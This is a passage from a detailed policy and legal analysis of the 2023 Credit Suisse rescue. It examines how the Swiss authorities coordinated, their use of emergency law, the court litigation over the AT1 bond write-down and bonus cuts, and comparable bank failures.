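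The veto would still have been hard to use once FINMA had signed the order. If the SNB had then refused to lend, a global bank would have collapsed within days, and the SNB would have had to reconcile its refusal with its duty to support financial stability. It had more influence before the order was signed, when it only needed to express doubts and FINMA had to decide whether to go ahead without a promise of money. Such influence leaves little record, which may be one reason the accounts of the weekend are unclear about who decided what.

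### Coordination without joint responsibility

Two memoranda of understanding governed how the authorities worked together. FINMA and the SNB had signed one in 2017 to divide their tasks. The other, which all three authorities renewed in 2019, established the Steering Committee and the Committee on Financial Crises. The finance minister chairs the Steering Committee, whose other members are the chairs of the SNB's governing board and FINMA's board of directors.

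The authorities agreed to exchange information, rehearse crises and consider how their actions would affect one another. But the memoranda call crisis management only a "common area of interest" and do not require the authorities to coordinate their decisions. The Steering Committee could agree which options to pursue, but it could not make FINMA sign an order or the SNB lend. No single body was responsible for ensuring that the order, the loans and the guarantee would all be available on the same day. This lack of formal structure worried the Expert Group, even though the authorities had found a solution.

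Information did not always reach the people who needed it. In 2022 the SNB began to see Credit Suisse as weaker than UBS and discussed this with FINMA, but according to the Parliamentary Investigation Committee, nobody told either joint committee at that stage. The Committee on Financial Crises discussed the results of the November 2022 valuation exercise, which helped make a restructuring a realistic alternative. The Steering Committee did not discuss them, and the investigators could not understand why. The finance minister and the SNB's chairman, who sat on the Steering Committee, therefore never discussed there some of the best evidence that FINMA could carry out its plan.

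FINMA also lacked information, because Jordan and Maurer did not tell it about all their "non-meetings" with the banks' chairmen. For most of these meetings, the inquiry could not establish the details of what was discussed. It judged the meetings of little use overall, except that the one with UBS's chairman raised the possibility of a takeover early. The idea of selling Credit Suisse to UBS thus came out of talks held by the two men whose institutions controlled the money, while FINMA was preparing the bail-in.

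### What the Federal Council knew

The seven ministers of the Federal Council first heard about Credit Suisse's critical state in August 2022, in a brief summary. Maurer updated them on 26 October, and Jordan gave them a longer briefing on 2 November. Maurer had the special meeting of 4 November cancelled, and much of the discussion then moved to a smaller finance committee of ministers. This committee met with the director of the Federal Office of Justice on 22 November and established that the government could create a backstop by emergency law. The full Federal Council discussed the bank again in December, when Maurer described its liquidity as low but stable.

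The ministers received their first written document on 1 February 2023, and it was still general. Officials were by then comparing the economic costs of the options, but they disagreed about the purpose of the comparison. Some wanted to identify the best option, while others only wanted to know what each would cost if it became necessary. They had not finished when the run began in March. On 18 March the ministers heard an oral account of the costs and consequences of every option, but they never received the detailed descriptions or the estimates. If the merger had failed, they would have had to choose an alternative the next day. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee considered this extremely late and doubted that the ministers knew enough to tell how far each option had advanced.

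These findings support the view that the authorities were unprepared, but the Federal Council was less prepared than FINMA. FINMA had an order ready to sign, while the ministers, who had to provide the guarantee, had only an oral summary. A takeover by UBS is much easier to understand from such a summary than the first bail-in of a global bank, and ministers are likely to regard an option they don't fully understand as risky.

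The inquiry was less critical of the outcome, finding the officials' assumptions and cost estimates plausible and the merger appropriate in the circumstances. The Swiss Parliament's summary said that no misconduct by the authorities had caused the crisis. The Federal Council (2024) welcomed this assessment on the day the report came out.

### How the authorities arrived at the merger

Nobody took minutes of the Steering Committee's meetings between 17 and 19 March. The authorities also failed to document some of their conversations with foreign counterparts. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee thought the lack of minutes was understandable given the time pressure, but it made some of the decisions harder to trace.

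The inquiry could still show that the finance ministry and the SNB had done much of the negotiating in the banks' place. Jordan and the state secretary for international finance, a senior finance ministry official, were closely involved in the price talks. The state secretary also mediated over the clause that would have let UBS withdraw. On Saturday, Keller-Sutter urged Credit Suisse's chairman to accept the offer.

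This was a much more active role than the authorities' public statements had suggested. The inquiry approved of the joint intervention because it had strengthened the authorities' position, but warned that this approach can obscure who is ultimately responsible. It also affected the choice between the options, because by Sunday the two institutions whose support a resolution needed had spent several days negotiating the alternative. They had good reasons to want a deal, but were no longer well placed to compare it impartially with FINMA's plan.

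Foreign authorities may also have influenced the choice. They had no vote on a Swiss resolution, but both a resolution and a merger needed their cooperation. According to the inquiry, it seems certain that the Swiss believed their foreign partners expected a financial meltdown if Credit Suisse went into "liquidation", and that these partners wanted to speed up a merger. This is hard to reconcile with foreign supervisors telling the Expert Group that they would have supported a resolution. The inquiry's loose use of "liquidation" may explain part of the difference. Foreign authorities could also have been ready to support a bail-in and still have preferred a merger. The inquiry's finding concerns what Swiss officials believed, and that belief could have discouraged them from choosing resolution even if it was mistaken.

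UBS had considerable bargaining power because there was no other realistic buyer, but the authorities told it that they could not meet some of its conditions and could meet others only in part. One condition concerned the write-off of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds, which FINMA later ordered.

The Federal Administrative Court examined who gained from that measure in a judgment of 1 October 2025. finews.asia's *What the AT1 Ruling Reveals About the Credit Suisse Rescue* quotes the judgment at length. On the Sunday afternoon, Credit Suisse had warned FINMA that the write-off would be a gift of about CHF 16 billion to the buyer's shareholders and was putting the whole transaction at risk. The court found that UBS profited by about CHF 16.5 billion. It treated the merger as a transaction between two private companies, citing Keller-Sutter's description of it as "a commercial solution". These findings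 establish what UBS gained but not that it dictated the terms, and the inquiry's account of the rejected conditions suggests that it could not.

### How emergency law changed the choice

The Swiss constitution allows the Federal Council to issue ordinances without parliament in an emergency. According to cash.ch's *Bundesrat will Anwendung von Notrecht transparenter machen*, the Council may do so only if the country's interests require it, if it has to avert a serious disturbance of public order, or if it cannot otherwise guarantee security. The Council used these powers during the Second World War and the Covid-19 pandemic.

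On the Wednesday of the crisis, the law did not allow the takeover in the form it eventually took. The SNB could not lend without collateral, the state could not guarantee such loans or cover UBS's losses, and the banks could not merge without asking their shareholders. Thursday's emergency ordinance and its extension on Sunday allowed all of this, so an option that was not in the resolution plan became lawful within days.

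A prepared plan normally has the advantage of an existing legal basis. FINMA's plan had one for the bail-in itself, because parliament had given FINMA the power to write off shares and convert bonds. But every option needed emergency law for its funding, so the ministers had little legal reason to prefer the plan. The Federal Council had no formal role in starting a resolution, but it could make the alternatives possible by changing the law quickly, which gave it more influence than a veto would have.

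Few people could check these measures in time. The Federal Office of Justice reviews whether emergency ordinances are constitutional. The authorities consulted it four times about Credit Suisse, twice during the acute crisis, and usually at short notice. The inquiry noted that the office cannot judge the main technical questions and relies on the specialised authorities, which in this case were managing the rescue.

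Lawyers disagreed from the start about whether the Federal Council was allowed to use emergency law. In plädoyer's *Es ist umstritten, ob Notrecht zulässig war* (2023), an interview with two constitutional lawyers, Paul Richli defended the government, arguing that the rules for large banks did not apply because the Banking Act does not cover a case of such extreme urgency. Andreas Stöckli thought many questions remained open and suggested a fast-track procedure at the Federal Supreme Court for people affected by emergency law. The Swiss Times' *Parliamentary committee calls for lessons to be learned from emergency merger* (2024) reported that the parliamentary inquiry later considered the use of emergency law lawful.

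The Federal Administrative Court reached the opposite conclusion about the ordinance's article on the AT1 bonds. It reasoned that emergency powers are for unforeseen situations that parliament has not addressed. But a bank run is an ordinary risk of banking, and since 2008 parliament had written detailed rules for the failure of large banks. In the court's view, the Federal Council was not free to set those rules aside in the kind of case they were designed for.

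This is a strong argument against replacing the statutory rules on who bears losses, but it is less convincing against the emergency loans, because parliament had not yet passed a law on a public backstop. The government was partly responsible for that gap. The FSB had recommended such backstops in 2016, and according to the Parliamentary Investigation Committee, FINMA and the SNB had wanted one by 2018 at the latest. The Federal Council did not settle the main points of a bill until spring 2022, and this delay was part of the reason it needed emergency law in March 2023.

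The Federal Supreme Court has been more favourable to the government in shareholders' compensation cases. In the first, a couple had bought Credit Suisse shares between 10 and 15 March 2023, according to cdbf.ch's *Credit Suisse/UBS Merger*. The court dismissed their claim in May 2025. It held that the shares had lost their value before the merger and that the market, not the Federal Council, had determined what they were still worth, according to SRF's *Bundesgericht weist erneut Klage von CS-Aktionär ab*.

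The second claimant had spent CHF 149,900 on Credit Suisse shares between 2014 and 2022. He received 533 UBS shares for his 12,000 and demanded CHF 140,783 from the state. According to the court's press release, Bundesgericht's *Klage gegen Eidgenossenschaft abgewiesen* (2025), he argued that the ordinance was unlawful and had caused his loss, that the Federal Council should have acted in autumn 2022, and that it had in effect allowed shareholders to be expropriated without full compensation. The court dismissed the claim on 7 October 2025 but did not publish its written reasons until September 2026.

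Those reasons directly address the use of emergency law. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026), a commentary of 10 September, reports that the judges considered March 2023 an emergency that met the conditions for emergency law. The commentator concluded that the Federal Council's powers reach far, but "with a but", and that the court had left doors open. *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026) also describes the decision as upholding the emergency powers and clarifying the limits of state liability.

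The ruling makes it harder to argue that the Federal Council had no right to use emergency law at all. But the case was about whether the state owed one shareholder compensation, and a court can reject such a claim without approving every article of an ordinance. FINMA and UBS have appealed the Administrative Court's judgment, according to SRF's *US-Berufungsgericht lehnt AT1-Klage gegen die Schweiz ab*. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) described the AT1 case as still pending on 22 October 2026. The Supreme Court has therefore not yet ruled on whether the Federal Council may use emergency law to change who bears the losses when parliament has already made rules about it.

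### Proposals to reallocate power

The Expert Group found no generally accepted way to divide power among a supervisor, a central bank and a finance ministry. Some countries have changed their arrangements several times, usually after a banking crisis. The group offered three ideas for further study but did not choose among them.

One proposal would let the finance ministry decide on a resolution after consulting the SNB, but only if FINMA proposes it. Supporters can argue that a supervisor should not make such an important political and economic decision alone. The change would also bring the law closer to what happened in March 2023. But FINMA's power to put a bank into resolution gives it authority over large banks in normal times, and the group warned against reassigning this power lightly. A bank that hopes to win over a minister has less reason to listen to its supervisor. Political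 pressure on FINMA had already increased before the crisis, and its chair resigned at the end of 2020 after his relations with the finance minister deteriorated. The proposal would also leave the SNB's veto in place, because the ministry would only have to consult the SNB.

The group also considered strengthening FINMA. Before ordering a resolution, FINMA could obtain a binding promise from the SNB of how much it would lend. The SNB could still refuse, but it would have to do so openly and early enough to leave time to look for another solution. Nobody knows beforehand how much lending a run will require, so the promise might be too small. A more radical version would let FINMA order the SNB to lend. This would remove the SNB's veto, but it would also reduce the SNB's independence and let FINMA risk the SNB's money. Neither version would have secured the federal guarantee in 2023.

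The United Kingdom has placed monetary policy, bank supervision and resolution in one institution. If Switzerland did the same, the SNB would take over at least the supervision of systemically important banks. The authority that ordered a resolution could then also fund it. But the SNB would hold a great deal of power, and it would become involved in legal and political disputes that could endanger its independence in monetary policy. It would have to separate supervision from its other work internally, because rescuing a bank can conflict with keeping prices stable or protecting its own balance sheet. Oversight of the SNB would also have to change, since its Bank Council is far removed from the government and parliament.

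The events of March 2023 suggest that a binding promise of liquidity would be the most useful of these changes. FINMA's main weakness was that it could order a resolution but not pay for it, and this change would address that with the least reorganisation. It would work best with a permanent backstop, so that FINMA would not have to wait for the Federal Council to issue emergency law.

Members of parliament have made their own proposals to limit emergency powers. One bill would require the Federal Council to explain why it needs emergency law, how the measure affects fundamental rights and whether it is compatible with higher law. In March 2026 the Federal Council supported this requirement, but opposed requiring equally detailed explanations for emergency ordinances based on existing statutes.

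A proposal to give parliament a binding veto over emergency credits is more controversial. In 2023 parliament rejected the guarantees for the Credit Suisse rescue after the six members of the Finance Delegation had approved them. cash.ch's *Bundesrat will parlamentarisches Veto bei Notkrediten verhindern* reports that the rejection was only symbolic because the government had already committed the money by contract. A committee of the lower house wants to require the government to reclaim the money and dissolve the contracts after such a rejection. In October 2026 the Federal Council asked parliament not to take up the bill, arguing that a guarantee that parliament could cancel would be practically worthless and that the UBS takeover would not have happened under such a rule.

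The Federal Council's argument is persuasive for a bank run, because money that parliament may take back a few weeks later will not reassure depositors. But it applies equally to a resolution, which would need the same kind of guarantees, so a binding veto would make both the prepared plan and the improvised alternative harder to carry out. Parliament would have more control if it approved the terms of a backstop before a crisis, when it can still refuse without causing a bank to fail.

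## The write-down of the AT1 bonds

Late on 19 March 2023, FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds. The bondholders lost about CHF 16.5 billion. Shareholders would normally lose everything before any bondholder loses anything, but they received UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion. About 3,000 investors challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, according to Insurance Journal (2025). More than three years later, the Swiss courts have not issued a final ruling on whether the order was lawful.

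### What each group received

| Group | Claim before the rescue | Prepared resolution | Takeover by UBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Shares with a market value of CHF 11 billion at the end of 2022 | Nothing | UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion |
| AT1 holders | CHF 16.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Holders of bail-in bonds | CHF 57 billion | All the shares in the recapitalised bank, worth perhaps CHF 29–84 billion | The same claims in full, now against UBS |

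The AT1 holders would also have received nothing in the prepared resolution, so choosing the takeover did not in itself make them poorer. They object that the takeover paid the shareholders, who ranked below them.

FINMA and UBS argued in their defence that the bonds would have become worthless under every available option, so the order had not harmed the holders. The Federal Administrative Court rejected this argument in a test case (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, *Teilentscheid vom 1. Oktober 2025*). It noted that FINMA could have carried out the merger with UBS as part of a restructuring plan. Swiss law would then have required FINMA to wipe out the shareholders first, and the bondholders could have appealed against a plan that cut their claims by more than the restructuring needed. UBS was willing to pay CHF 3 billion for the bank, which suggested to the court that a cut to zero was unnecessary.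 The court concluded only that it could not rule out that the holders would have received something.

UBS's figures support the court's doubt. In May 2023, UBS told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it expected to acquire Credit Suisse for $24.8 billion (about CHF 22 billion) less than the bank's net assets were worth. That difference included the gain from the AT1 bonds. Without it, UBS would still have had an accounting gain of about CHF 6 billion, although it also faced restructuring costs and higher capital requirements.

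The payment to the shareholders accounts for only a small part of the bondholders' loss. If the CHF 3 billion had gone to the AT1 holders instead, they would have received about 18 centimes for each franc owed. The bonds had traded at roughly 30 centimes the previous Friday. To recover the full amount, the holders have to show that Credit Suisse had no right to write off the bonds.

The contracts allowed a different order of losses from the normal one, so the normal order does not settle that question. The bank had to write off the bonds if its CET1 fell below 7% of risk-weighted assets, and when a bank's ratio is just under 7%, its shareholders still have equity. FINMA and UBS stressed that the bond documents included a warning of total loss and that the holders had earned above-average interest for taking this risk. Buyers had accepted that they might lose everything while shareholders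 kept something, but only if one of the agreed triggers occurred.

### The viability event

The test case concerns three companies that together held $6.4 million of a $1.5 billion issue from December 2020. The terms contain two triggers. The first, the "contingency event", is the fall in the CET1 ratio, which everyone agrees did not happen. FINMA relied on the second, the "viability event", which has two versions that the court calls type A and type B.

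FINMA based its order on type B, which has four conditions:

- The usual ways of improving the bank's capital are inadequate or impracticable at the time.
- The public sector has irrevocably committed extraordinary support to Credit Suisse Group, beyond ordinary transactions.
- This support "has, or imminently will have, the effect of improving CSG's capital adequacy".
- In FINMA's judgement, the group would otherwise have become insolvent, been unable to pay a material part of its debts, or had to stop doing business.

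The main dispute is about the third condition. Credit Suisse received support in the form of loans, which increase a bank's assets and debts by the same amount and so leave its equity unchanged. The bondholders therefore argued that the support had improved the bank's liquidity but not its capital, which had met the regulatory requirements throughout.

FINMA replied that the loans had protected the bank's capital indirectly. A company's accounts normally value its assets on the assumption that it will stay in business. Without the loans, Credit Suisse's operating banks would have had to close and value their assets at forced-sale prices. The holding company's main assets were its stakes in these banks and its loans to them, so its own capital would have shrunk or disappeared. UBS added that the fair comparison was between Credit Suisse with the rescue package and Credit Suisse without any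 prospect of one.

FINMA also relied on the Swiss Capital Adequacy Ordinance, which sets out what the terms of an AT1 bond must contain. At the time, the ordinance required the bonds to be written off or converted, at the latest, before the bank used public assistance. It did not say that the assistance had to improve the bank's capital, so the loans would have been enough to trigger a write-off. FINMA wanted the court to read the contract broadly in light of this rule.

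Both readings have some support in the text. The fourth condition mentions a bank that cannot pay its debts, so whoever drafted the clause had thought about liquidity. But the conditions must all be met, and under FINMA's reading the third adds little, because nearly any loan that saves a bank from closing also saves it from having to value its assets at forced-sale prices.

### Article 5a

FINMA did not rely on the contract alone. The judgment contains a timetable of that Sunday evening.

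| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:24 | Credit Suisse emails FINMA that it sees no viability event and asks it not to trigger the write-off |
| 18:24 | FINMA replies that it will order the write-off unless the bank triggers it immediately |
| 18:44 | Credit Suisse asks FINMA for a formal order |
| 20:00 | The Federal Council's amendment adding Article 5a to the emergency ordinance takes effect |
| 22:01 | FINMA emails the order to the bank |

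Article 5a, a single sentence, allowed FINMA, "at the time of the credit approval", to order the borrower and its financial group to write off AT1 capital. It set no further conditions and did not mention the terms of the bonds. On its face, it applied whether or not a viability event had occurred.

The timetable suggests that FINMA first meant to rely on the contract, and the government then gave it a second legal basis in case the bank's objection proved right. In a statement four days later, FINMA (2023) said it had relied on both the prospectuses and the emergency ordinance, and that the write-off did not include the bank's tier 2 bonds, which rank above AT1 bonds.

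In its email, Credit Suisse also objected that the write-off would bring in no cash, and that if FINMA wrote off AT1 bonds in a mere liquidity crisis, such bonds would be much harder to sell in future. By asking for a formal order, the bank avoided declaring a viability event that it did not believe had happened.

### How the court read the contract

FINMA first argued that the bondholders could not appeal, because it had addressed its order only to the bank. The court let them appeal because they had lost exactly what the bank had gained. It then treated the bond terms as an ordinary private contract.

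Swiss judges first try to establish what both parties meant. If they can't, they ask how a reasonable reader would have understood the words. The court concluded from Credit Suisse's email that the bank and the bondholders read the clause in the same way. This is one of the weaker steps in the judgment, because the bank wrote the email in 2023, while negotiating over terms it disliked, and so the email is weak evidence of what the bank meant when it issued the bonds in 2020.

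The court also reached this result from the clause's wording, so its decision did not depend on the email. In its view, support can improve a bank's capital adequacy only if the capital was inadequate before. The clause therefore applied only if Credit Suisse had fallen short of its capital requirements and needed public support for that reason. A write-off adds equity but no cash, so it makes sense to tie it to a shortage of equity.

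The court also rejected the argument from the Capital Adequacy Ordinance. Nobody disputed that the contract was narrower than the ordinance required. But the ordinance sets out what a bank must put into its terms and what FINMA must check before approving them. FINMA had approved these terms, and investors had bought the bonds on that basis. FINMA could not later use the ordinance to give the contract a meaning its words did not have.

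That weekend, FINMA considered Credit Suisse solvent but expected it to run out of cash. Ten days later, the Federal Council told parliament that the bank had met its capital requirements at all times. The court was willing to defer to FINMA's technical judgement about the bank's capital, but that judgement supported the bondholders' case.

FINMA weakened its case on the bonds by saying that its resolution plan was ready, with a restructuring order it could sign that Sunday. The court reasoned that, if this was true, closing Credit Suisse's banks was not the only alternative to the rescue loans, so FINMA could not assume that the bank would otherwise have had to value its assets at forced-sale prices.

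This step is open to criticism, because the restructuring was an alternative to the merger that also needed SNB loans, whereas FINMA's argument concerned a world without public loans. The Federal Supreme Court could accept this criticism and still find FINMA's reading of the clause too far-fetched. The Administrative Court gave that as a separate reason for rejecting FINMA's reading, and added that a bank that drafts unclear terms cannot rely on a surprising interpretation of them against its investors.

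The federal loss guarantee of up to CHF 9 billion looked more like capital support than the loans did, because the state promised to bear losses. But the clause required a commitment to Credit Suisse Group, and the state gave the guarantee to UBS, which was legally a separate company until the merger closed in June 2023. FINMA would have had a better argument if the state had given the guarantee to Credit Suisse directly, although the bank would still have been meeting its capital requirements.

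FINMA first invoked the type A trigger in court. This trigger applies if FINMA has told the bank that writing off the AT1 bonds, together with its other bonds of this kind, is essential to prevent the bank's failure. The court found no sign that FINMA had told Credit Suisse this. The bank still had $2.5 billion of tier 2 notes outstanding, whose terms defined the trigger in the same way, and FINMA had not ordered it to write them off. FINMA answered that the notes had stopped counting towards the bank's capital in August 2022 and were meant to absorb losses only in a formal restructuring. The court replied that the AT1 terms covered any tier 2 instrument that the bank could write off under that instrument's own terms.

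Since neither version of the trigger had occurred, the court concluded that FINMA had instructed Credit Suisse to break its contract.

### Property rights and the ordinance

The Swiss constitution protects contractual claims as property. The bondholders had agreed to lose their claims if a viability event occurred, so in that case FINMA's order would not have interfered with their property. Without such an event, FINMA had taken their claims away, and an interference this serious needs a clear basis in an act of parliament.

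FINMA cited its power to take protective measures when a bank is in danger of insolvency. The Banking Act's examples include instructing the management, closing the bank and postponing payments. The court held that such measures are temporary and must be directed mainly at the bank. The write-down permanently ended the AT1 holders' claims, whereas a depositor whose payment is postponed still has a claim. In an earlier case about passing client data to a foreign authority, the Federal Supreme Court had held that FINMA may not order a measure merely because it would help to save a bank.

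That left Article 5a, in which the court found several independent faults. Parliament had not passed it. It was too vague, because it did not specify when FINMA could use the power or how much capital it could write off. The court noted that the Federal Council had later added a more precise rule, in force since January 2025, to the Capital Adequacy Ordinance. The Council had also left the whole decision to FINMA, although only the Council may exercise emergency powers. Finally, the court held that Article 5a was not valid emergency law, because parliament had already made rules for failing banks and the Council was not free to override them.

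The article's most expensive fault may be that it provided no compensation. The court classed the write-off as a formal expropriation, for which the constitution requires full compensation. Under the case law the court cited, the owner keeps the right until the state has provided that compensation. If that applies here, the bondholders' claims may never have ended.

FINMA can win the appeal on the contract alone, because if a viability event occurred, FINMA took no property and did not need Article 5a. If it loses on the contract, it has to defend an ordinance in which the court found several faults, each probably enough to defeat it. The contract is therefore FINMA's easier argument, and the bondholders' case is weakest on the meaning of three or four words about capital adequacy.

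### What the court left open

The Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order because the order lacked a legal basis, according to the court's public summary, *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025). This partial decision did not undo the write-off or give the bondholders their money back, because Credit Suisse had already carried out the order in March 2023. The court has not yet ruled on the bondholders' separate request to reverse the write-off.

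The court also did not decide whether the other conditions of the type B trigger had been met, or what "credit approval" meant in Article 5a. The Finance Delegation approved the federal guarantees on 19 March, but parliament rejected them in April. If the phrase referred to parliament's approval, FINMA never had the power to order the write-down, even under the emergency ordinance.

It is also unclear who would pay. *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse's AT1 debt* (Clancy and Wilkes, 2025) reports that the ruling could leave UBS with billions in liabilities, "or not". If the bonds still exist, UBS owes the money, because it took over Credit Suisse's debts in the merger. If the write-off was effective but unlawful, the bondholders might instead claim compensation from the state. One can argue that UBS should pay because it gained from the write-off, or that the state should because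 the authorities ordered it. UBS would no doubt reply that it had agreed to pay CHF 3 billion for a bank without these debts.

### The appeals

FINMA announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court one day after the judgment became public, as Swissinfo's *FINMA appeals decision on Credit Suisse AT1 bonds* reports. UBS also appealed. The judgment is therefore not final, and for now the bonds remain written off and nobody has to pay. On 22 October 2025, the Federal Administrative Court suspended all the other AT1 cases until the Supreme Court decides the test case, according to its *Suspension of AT1 cases* (2025).

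The case was still pending before the Supreme Court on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz. If the court sides with FINMA on the contract, most of the other claims will probably fail too, at least where the bonds had the same terms. If it sides with the bondholders, they will return to the lower court to argue about reversing the write-off. Insurance Journal noted in 2025 that any compensation could be years away. *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (cdbf.ch, 2025) called the lower court's judgment an important step in "what promises to be a long legal saga".

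### The cancelled bonuses

As part of the rescue, the finance ministry also ordered Credit Suisse to cancel unpaid bonuses for its executive board and to cut them by 50% and 25% for the next two levels of management. The Federal Administrative Court sided with a test group of 12 employees in March 2025, but the Supreme Court overturned that decision on 16 September 2026. The Supreme Court's ruling, published in October 2026, could affect about 1,000 people, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*.

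The two courts disagreed about Article 10a of the Banking Act, under which the Federal Council must restrict bonuses at a systemically important bank that receives state aid. cash.ch's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* explains that Article 10a provides for measures "for the duration" of the support. The lower court took this to mean that the Federal Council could only postpone bonuses. The Supreme Court held that the phrase limits when the Federal Council may act, and that the measures themselves can be permanent. It relied partly on the Federal Council's original explanation of the law to parliament, according to which the measures could go as far as cancelling bonuses.

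FINMA and UBS can take some encouragement from this. The Supreme Court found the lower court's reading too narrow and gave weight to the purpose of the rules for large banks. If it takes the same approach to the bonds, it may give more weight to the Capital Adequacy Ordinance, which was meant to make AT1 holders bear losses before the public had to help. The court also noted that the employees' pay plans included notice that bonuses could be cancelled, much as the bond documents included notice that investors could lose everything. UBS's repayment of the state aid did not change the court's view. It said employees would still have benefited from the aid if their bonuses had only been delayed, which would create "perverse incentives".

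But the two cases differ most importantly in their legal basis. Parliament had passed Article 10a long before the crisis, and it expressly allowed the government to restrict bonuses. The AT1 order rests on a private contract and on an article that was two hours old when FINMA used it. The losses also differ greatly in size. According to cash.ch, the employees lost CHF 68,000 on average and had each received about CHF 1.4 million in cash in their last year, which helped the court to find the cuts reasonable. The bondholders lost everything they had invested in the bonds.

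The ruling therefore gives some indication of how the Supreme Court interprets banking statutes, but little indication of whether the government can act without one. The same is true of the court's September decision on the shareholder's compensation claim. In that decision, the court accepted that March 2023 was an emergency. The bondholders can concede this and still argue that the emergency did not justify this particular article.

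### Staff awards linked to the bonds

A third group, Credit Suisse employees who had been paid in "contingent capital awards", lost money because the awards were tied to the AT1 bonds. On 20 March 2023 the bank asked FINMA to confirm that its order did not cover the awards. FINMA replied two days later that the order did.

Credit Suisse went to court over the cancelled staff awards but withdrew its request for interim protection, and the court closed the case on 15 May 2023 (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, *Keine Beschwerde der Credit Suisse Group AG*, 2023). FINMA therefore considers its decision on the awards final. The October 2025 judgment deals only with the order on the bonds, so it does not restore the awards, even though FINMA cancelled both the bonds and the awards on the same reasoning.

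Former employees in the United States have taken their claims over these awards to arbitration, with split results. The arbitrators interpret pay agreements, and one panel's decision does not bind the next, so their decisions are a poor guide to how the Swiss Supreme Court will interpret the bonds.

### Claims outside Switzerland

Bondholders also sued Switzerland in New York. They lost in the first court and again on appeal in July 2026 (Frank 2026, *CS-Übernahme*). The obstacle was sovereign immunity, the principle that one country's courts do not normally hear claims against another country. The court could therefore dismiss the case without deciding whether the write-off was lawful.

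American law makes an exception to foreign states' immunity from suit for their commercial activities. To use it, the bondholders would have to present the write-off as something a private company might also have done. That fits poorly with their argument in Switzerland, which the Administrative Court accepted, that the state used its public powers to take their property.

Investment treaties offer some foreign holders a way around immunity, because the signatory states often agree in advance to arbitrate with investors. A treaty claim depends on the investor's nationality and on whether the treaty counts a bond as an investment. The investor must also show that Switzerland took the bond without compensation or treated its holder unfairly. The finding that the write-off was an expropriation would support such a claim, but the Supreme Court may still overturn it, so both sides have a reason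 to wait for its decision.

### The market for AT1 bonds

EU and British authorities distanced themselves from the Swiss decision the next working day. The Single Resolution Board, the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority said in a joint statement that shares absorb losses first and that AT1 bonds follow only once the shares are used up. The Bank of England told investors to expect losses in the order in which their claims rank.

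They could say this partly because their laws work differently. The international Basel III standards let a country put the trigger for an AT1 write-off in either the bond contracts or legislation. According to the Administrative Court, Switzerland chose contracts. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *AT1 Write-down and conversion triggers* that British and EU law does not require contractual triggers like Credit Suisse's, but gives the authorities a statutory power to write down or convert AT1 bonds in such circumstances. The firm concluded that the Swiss case should have limited relevance for British and EU banks.

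Prices of other banks' AT1 bonds fell sharply on Monday, 20 March, and European banks sold hardly any new ones until June. Credit Suisse had warned that such bonds would become hard to sell, but this was true for only a few months. In November 2023 UBS sold $3.5 billion of them and received orders for several times that amount. It had to offer 9.25% interest, compared with 4.5% on Credit Suisse's 2020 issue, though interest rates in general had risen a lot in between.

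UBS also changed the terms of its new AT1 bonds so that, once its shareholders had agreed, a trigger would convert the bonds into UBS shares instead of cancelling them. Holders could still lose most of their money, but they would own part of the bank alongside the old shareholders, so a rescue could no longer pay the shareholders while leaving the AT1 holders with nothing.

The recovery suggests that investors saw the write-off as peculiar to Swiss contracts and Swiss emergency law, rather than as a sign that AT1 bonds everywhere ranked below shares. It is weaker evidence about the contagion a full bail-in might have caused, because the takeover had also removed the danger of a disorderly failure.

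### Triggers written in advance

Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds had one precise trigger and one that required judgement, and neither worked as the authorities needed. The precise trigger, a 7% CET1 threshold, was useless in March 2023 because the bank was failing with a ratio of about 14%. The other, a viability event, was meant to cover cases that a single number would miss, but it relied on terms such as "capital adequacy", and FINMA and the bank disagreed about what these meant on the day they had to apply them.

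Much of the trouble was avoidable. The Capital Adequacy Ordinance required a write-off before any public assistance, while the contract covered only assistance that improved the bank's capital. FINMA approved the narrower wording, and the difference did no harm until FINMA had to apply the clause during a bank run. Testing the clause on the case of a bank with plenty of capital but no cash would probably have exposed the problem. FINMA had practised the valuation and data delivery for a bail-in several times, but those exercises tested whether the bank could produce the figures, not whether a court would accept that the trigger had occurred.

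Copying the ordinance's wording into the contract would have created its own problem, because a trigger that is easy to meet can make people avoid the help it is tied to. Credit Suisse had already avoided emergency loans in late 2022, partly because it feared the publicity. If any public assistance had also wiped out its AT1 bonds, the bank would have had a much stronger reason not to ask, and investors would have sold the bonds at the first rumour of a central bank loan. The contract's exception for ordinary transactions avoided this problem.

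A statutory power is easier to defend than a contractual trigger because the authority does not have to prove what a bank and its investors meant. But parliament has to pass it before the crisis. Article 5a gave FINMA a very broad power, and one of the main arguments against it was that the government wrote it in haste.

Parliament had already given FINMA a statutory power to write off the bonds in a resolution. The authorities preferred the merger partly because of the legal risk of a bail-in. But the merger also carried a legal risk, which now amounts to a disputed debt of CHF 16.5 billion.

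## Whether a resolution plan would be used next time

Credit Suisse is still the only G-SIB to have come close to resolution, so evidence of what governments do with resolution plans comes mainly from smaller banks. Six of these failed in 2017 and 2023, in countries where the authorities had the legal tools to resolve them.

### Six failures and four decisions

| Bank | Use of the prepared tools | Who bore losses | Exception |
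|---|---|---|---|
| Banco Popular (Spain, June 2017) | Yes: write-off of its capital and sale to Santander for €1 | Shareholders, AT1 holders and tier 2 holders | None |
| Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca (Italy, June 2017) | No: liquidation under Italian law, with the healthy business going to Intesa Sanpaolo | Shareholders, subordinated bondholders and the Italian state | About €4.8 billion of state cash and up to €12 billion of guarantees; compensation for many small bondholders |
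| Silicon Valley Bank (US, March 2023) | Yes: bridge bank, then sale to First Citizens | Shareholders, bondholders and the deposit insurance fund | Full protection of deposits above the insured limit |
| Signature Bank (US, March 2023) | Yes: bridge bank, then sale of most of the business to Flagstar | Shareholders, bondholders and the deposit insurance fund | Full protection of deposits above the insured limit |
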